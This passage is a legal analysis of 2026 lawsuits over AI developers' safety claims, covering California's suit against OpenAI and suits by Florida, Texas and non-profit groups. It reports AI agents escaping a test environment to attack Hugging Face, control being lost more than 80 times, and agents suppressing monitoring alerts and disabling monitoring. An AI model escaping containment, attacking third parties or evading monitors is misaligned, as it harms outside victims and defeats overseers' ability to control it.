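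In the EU, the website pledge alone probably would not fall under Article 6(2)(b), because the developer wrote it only for itself. If the developer had signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI and advertised this to consumers, the article could apply to the code's commitment on outside evaluation. That commitment has exceptions, but they are specific enough for a court to treat the rest as firm. A breach is harder to verify because the full evaluation report goes only to the AI Office. But the directive lets courts require a trader to prove its factual claims and treat them as false if it does not.

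The remedies written into EU law are stronger. Consumers misled by the pledge may be entitled to compensation, a lower price or an end to their contract. When national authorities act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. Consumers and authorities would still have to show that the pledge was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

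A hospital attacked by someone using the model could not sue under Section 5, which only the FTC enforces, or claim the directive's remedies, which are for consumers. A rival developer might have a better chance in Germany, where competitors can ask a court to stop misleading advertising. A company that pays for outside tests has a good reason to sue one that advertises such tests without having them done.

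## The 2026 lawsuits over AI developers' safety claims

Three American states have asked courts to hold OpenAI liable for what it has told the public about safety. Florida and Texas mainly challenge claims about ChatGPT as a product, while California challenges claims about how OpenAI develops and tests its models, which are much closer to the promises in safety frameworks. Four non-profit groups have also sued five developers, but they rely less on broken promises than on the companies' own warnings. All four cases seem to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December 2026.

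### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents reached five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances and contrasts them with its alleged conduct:

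| What OpenAI assured the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and experimented with models |
| It monitored its models robustly, and ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
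| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | It kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and lost control of agents more than 80 times |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This is useful evidence, but breaking an unpublished policy doesn't by itself mislead anyone. The state has to connect the policy to something OpenAI said in public, for example by showing that OpenAI described a monitoring procedure to its customers and then didn't follow it.

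OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the roughly 80 incidents, according to Xinhua. Not disclosing the rest is deceptive only if OpenAI's other statements gave people reason to expect a full account. OpenAI says most of the incidents it has identified were low severity and had little or no impact.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company whose disclosures are used against it may publish less in future, unless a law requires it to publish.

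California may be able to rely on a firmer promise than any of these. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This agreement avoids the main weakness of a public pledge because OpenAI made it with an official who can enforce it. However, the only laws listed in the caption of the state's complaint are the Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance.

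### The three grounds of the Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A broken pledge fits each category differently, as with the hypothetical developer that promises an outside cyber test before every release and then skips it.

A practice is *unlawful* if it breaks another law, which the claimant in effect borrows. Skipping the test is not unlawful merely because the developer promised to run it. But if the promise was in a framework that SB 53 requires the developer to follow, the claimant could try to borrow SB 53. This ground can cover a wide range of conduct. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a private suit in which the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence.

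California's courts have never settled what makes a practice *unfair* to consumers. Some weigh the harm against the benefits, while others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy the legislature has adopted. Under either approach, skipping the safety test could be unfair even if the developer had promised nothing. The pledge would still be useful evidence, as it would in a negligence case.

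The *fraudulent* ground suits a broken pledge best. Despite the name, the state has to prove only that the statement was likely to deceive members of the public, not that the developer intended to deceive them. This is close to the federal test for deception, and it centres the case on the pledge itself.

Private claimants must prove more than the attorney general. Under a 2004 ballot measure, they must have lost money or property because of the practice, and if they claim the practice was fraudulent, they generally must also show that they relied on the statement. A hospital attacked with the help of the developer's model could show a loss, but it would have trouble showing reliance because it probably never read the pledge.

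The nuisance claim does not need a pledge either. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint manufacturers liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. Their marketing was essential to that result, and OpenAI can answer that it did not promote the dangerous activity to anyone. It can also argue that a nuisance is a continuing condition and that it has since tightened its controls.

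### What follows if California does not use SB 53

The caption does not cite SB 53, so the state does not appear to be seeking the penalty in that law. Bonta could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, by claiming under the unlawful ground that OpenAI violated it. But the complaint's introduction refers to OpenAI's "internal policies", not to the published framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

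The state has good reasons to leave SB 53 out. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face caused no catastrophe, so the state would have to argue about what the attack might have led to. Suing under the Unfair Competition Law avoids both that argument and SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

If the case goes ahead without SB 53, a victory for the state would show that general consumer law covers statements about how a company tests its models, wherever the company made them, but not that a safety framework is itself enforceable. In some ways that would be more important than a ruling that frameworks are enforceable, since nearly every state has a similar consumer law and only three have laws on frameworks. But a developer that never publicly described its test environment would not be liable on the fraudulent ground.

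### How much California could recover

The state wants an order to stop the alleged practices, along with restitution and any profits OpenAI made from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the maximum for both defendants would be

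80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. If the court instead counted 100,000 customers who had each received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $500 million, or nearly four days' revenue.

The larger figure is plausible. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted deceptive communications, such as brochures, one by one and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. A claim based on misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more than one based on the incidents themselves, but the state would have to show how many people received the statements. That should be easier for a sales email than for a technical blog post.

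### Florida and Texas on ChatGPT

Florida filed the first of the state suits on 1 June 2026, against five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman. It sued mainly under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages, profits and an injunction.

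In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state objects to OpenAI saying that safety is "core to our mission" and telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also objects to OpenAI advertising ChatGPT for tasks such as running a farm or managing one's health without mentioning that the answers can be wrong, and to Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and made children dependent on it.

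These claims vary a lot in legal strength. The remark about experts is close to puffery, and a mission statement is hard to prove false. An assurance to parents is more specific, concerns children's safety, and is plainly meant to influence whether a family uses the product.

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, a state law to protect children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresents ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and that the chatbot falsely presents itself as having human emotions. Parts of the complaint match Florida's almost word for word, with "Texans" in place of "Floridians".

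The Texas penalties are also up to $10,000 per violation, but the injunction the state seeks could matter more. Texas wants OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT and to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). OpenAI has never promised the public anything like that. If a judge granted the request, a suit about misleading advertising would create a licensing system for one company.

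Politics may have influenced the timing of the suit. Attorney General Ken Paxton was then in a close race for the US Senate. Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign, Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. The claims could still be valid, and Florida had already made most of them. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to Boone.

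### Claims about products and claims about development

| | California | Florida | Texas | Non-profit groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | 16 November | 1 June | 23 October | 12 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI and Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main law | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Deceptive Trade Practices Act, SCOPE Act | Unfair Competition Law |
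| Safety claims attacked | Testing is secure and closely monitored | ChatGPT is safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers | ChatGPT is safe and reliable | Few, as the groups rely mainly on the companies' warnings |
| Penalties sought | $2,500 per violation by each defendant | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $10,000 per violation | None |

A claim about a product fits into consumer law much more easily than a claim about testing. The parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is the customer, and the child who uses it is the person at risk. When the claim is about testing, the customers are OpenAI's subscribers, who probably don't read it, and the victim is a company that the agents attack and that never relied on the claim.

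Voluntary safety commitments mostly concern development, so Florida and Texas could win everything they ask for without establishing that such commitments are enforceable. One allegation in Florida's suit might be an exception. According to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, the state alleges that OpenAI devoted 1–2% of its computing power to safety instead of the 20% it had promised. That pledge is unusually measurable, but OpenAI's July 2023 promise was for 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. OpenAI's computing power has grown enormously since then, so a small share of today's total might still satisfy the original wording. Florida would need the actual quantities to prove a breach, and only OpenAI has them.

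### The suit against five developers

The consumer organisation Public Citizen and three smaller non-profit groups concerned with online safety and AI want an injunction to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing only under the Unfair Competition Law and are not asking for money. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems.

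The groups quote the companies' own warnings of danger and agree with them, whereas California alleges false promises of safety. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups conclude that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and know of no reliable way to control their systems.

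A company therefore risks a suit like California's if it reassures the public and a suit like this one if it warns them. The second risk is smaller, because an accurate warning deceives nobody and a court is much less likely to halt an industry than to fine a company for a false statement. California judges can also decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would involve them in complex policy decisions, and an order to freeze AI development would likely qualify.

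The groups must first show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The groups have a reasonable chance on this point, but the time they spent preparing the lawsuit will not count as a loss.

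Another non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That legal claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised.

### The companies' replies and likely defences

OpenAI says that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company points out that it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged similar attacks by their own models. But OpenAI's reply is a better defence against the claim of unfairness than against the claim of deception, because if it knew that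 nobody could reliably contain such models, it had even more reason not to promise strict control.

In response to Texas, OpenAI said that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants safety policies that apply to the whole industry. The five companies sued by the non-profit groups did not immediately comment when Swenson asked.

OpenAI can argue that hardly any customer chose ChatGPT because of its test environments. The states do not have to prove that anyone relied on the claims, but they probably have to show that the claims would matter to a reasonable consumer. California's best witnesses may be businesses that let OpenAI's agents work inside their computer systems, since those businesses have an obvious interest in whether OpenAI can control the agents.

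The defence that a statement was only opinion or aspiration should succeed for "safety is core to our mission" and fail for "we monitor every test", which is either true or false. Texas may be less forgiving than other states. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns that calling a technology "safe" could create liability there even if the company meant only to describe its policies or priorities. The article adds that statements in blog posts and interviews could count, as well as those in advertisements.

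The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a free speech defense depends largely on whether a post about AI safety is commercial. The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, and an activist sued under the Unfair Competition Law. California's Supreme Court held 4–3 that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. A California judge would probably treat OpenAI's factual descriptions of its testing the same way. The state would find it harder to use research papers and testimony to legislators.

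**Federal preemption.** Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so little federal law could override the states' claims. Florida has also disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Even a future federal law might not block these suits. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the US Supreme Court let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes under a state's deceptive practices law, although a federal statute barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The majority reasoned that the duty not to deceive is general. States will defend this power. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 36 attorneys general had already written to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

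Defendants may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* explains that claimants try to avoid it by challenging a product's design instead of its content. Claims about a broken promise can survive even when design claims fail. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered claims against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others, and allegedly never did. The court dismissed the claims about the app's design but let those about the promise proceed.

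Finally, OpenAI may deny that it caused the harm. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company made this argument against a California family, blaming their son's misuse of ChatGPT. The defence could matter for Florida's negligence claim, but much less for civil penalties over a deceptive statement, which do not require an injury.

### Rulings that would settle the question

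OpenAI will probably begin by asking the California court to dismiss some or all of the claims on the ground that they would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The reasons for the decision will be more informative than whether the case survives. If the judge rejects the fraudulent ground and lets the nuisance claim continue, the state could still win, but the victory would say nothing about pledges. Four rulings would be especially useful:

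- **Whether assurances about internal testing are statements of fact.** If a judge treats "constant oversight" as mere aspiration, few sentences in any safety framework would be firm enough to support a claim.
- **Whether they matter to consumers.** A ruling that they don't would confine this kind of suit to product claims like those of Florida and Texas.
- **Whether a claimant can borrow SB 53 under the unlawful ground.** SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalty, and a court would have to decide whether private claimants can get an injunction for the same breach.
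- **How to count violations.** This would determine whether breaking a pledge costs a large developer minutes of revenue or days.

A settlement might prevent all four. OpenAI could accept detailed duties on testing and monitoring without admitting anything, and California could enforce them. As with the FTC's privacy settlements, no judge would have ruled on the legal theory. The public could also learn less about what happened, because a settlement can keep internal records private that a trial would make public.

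More cases may follow. Fifteen states have jointly demanded information from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the danger their technology poses to consumers' digital security, and the European Commission is asking about some of the same incidents under the AI Act.
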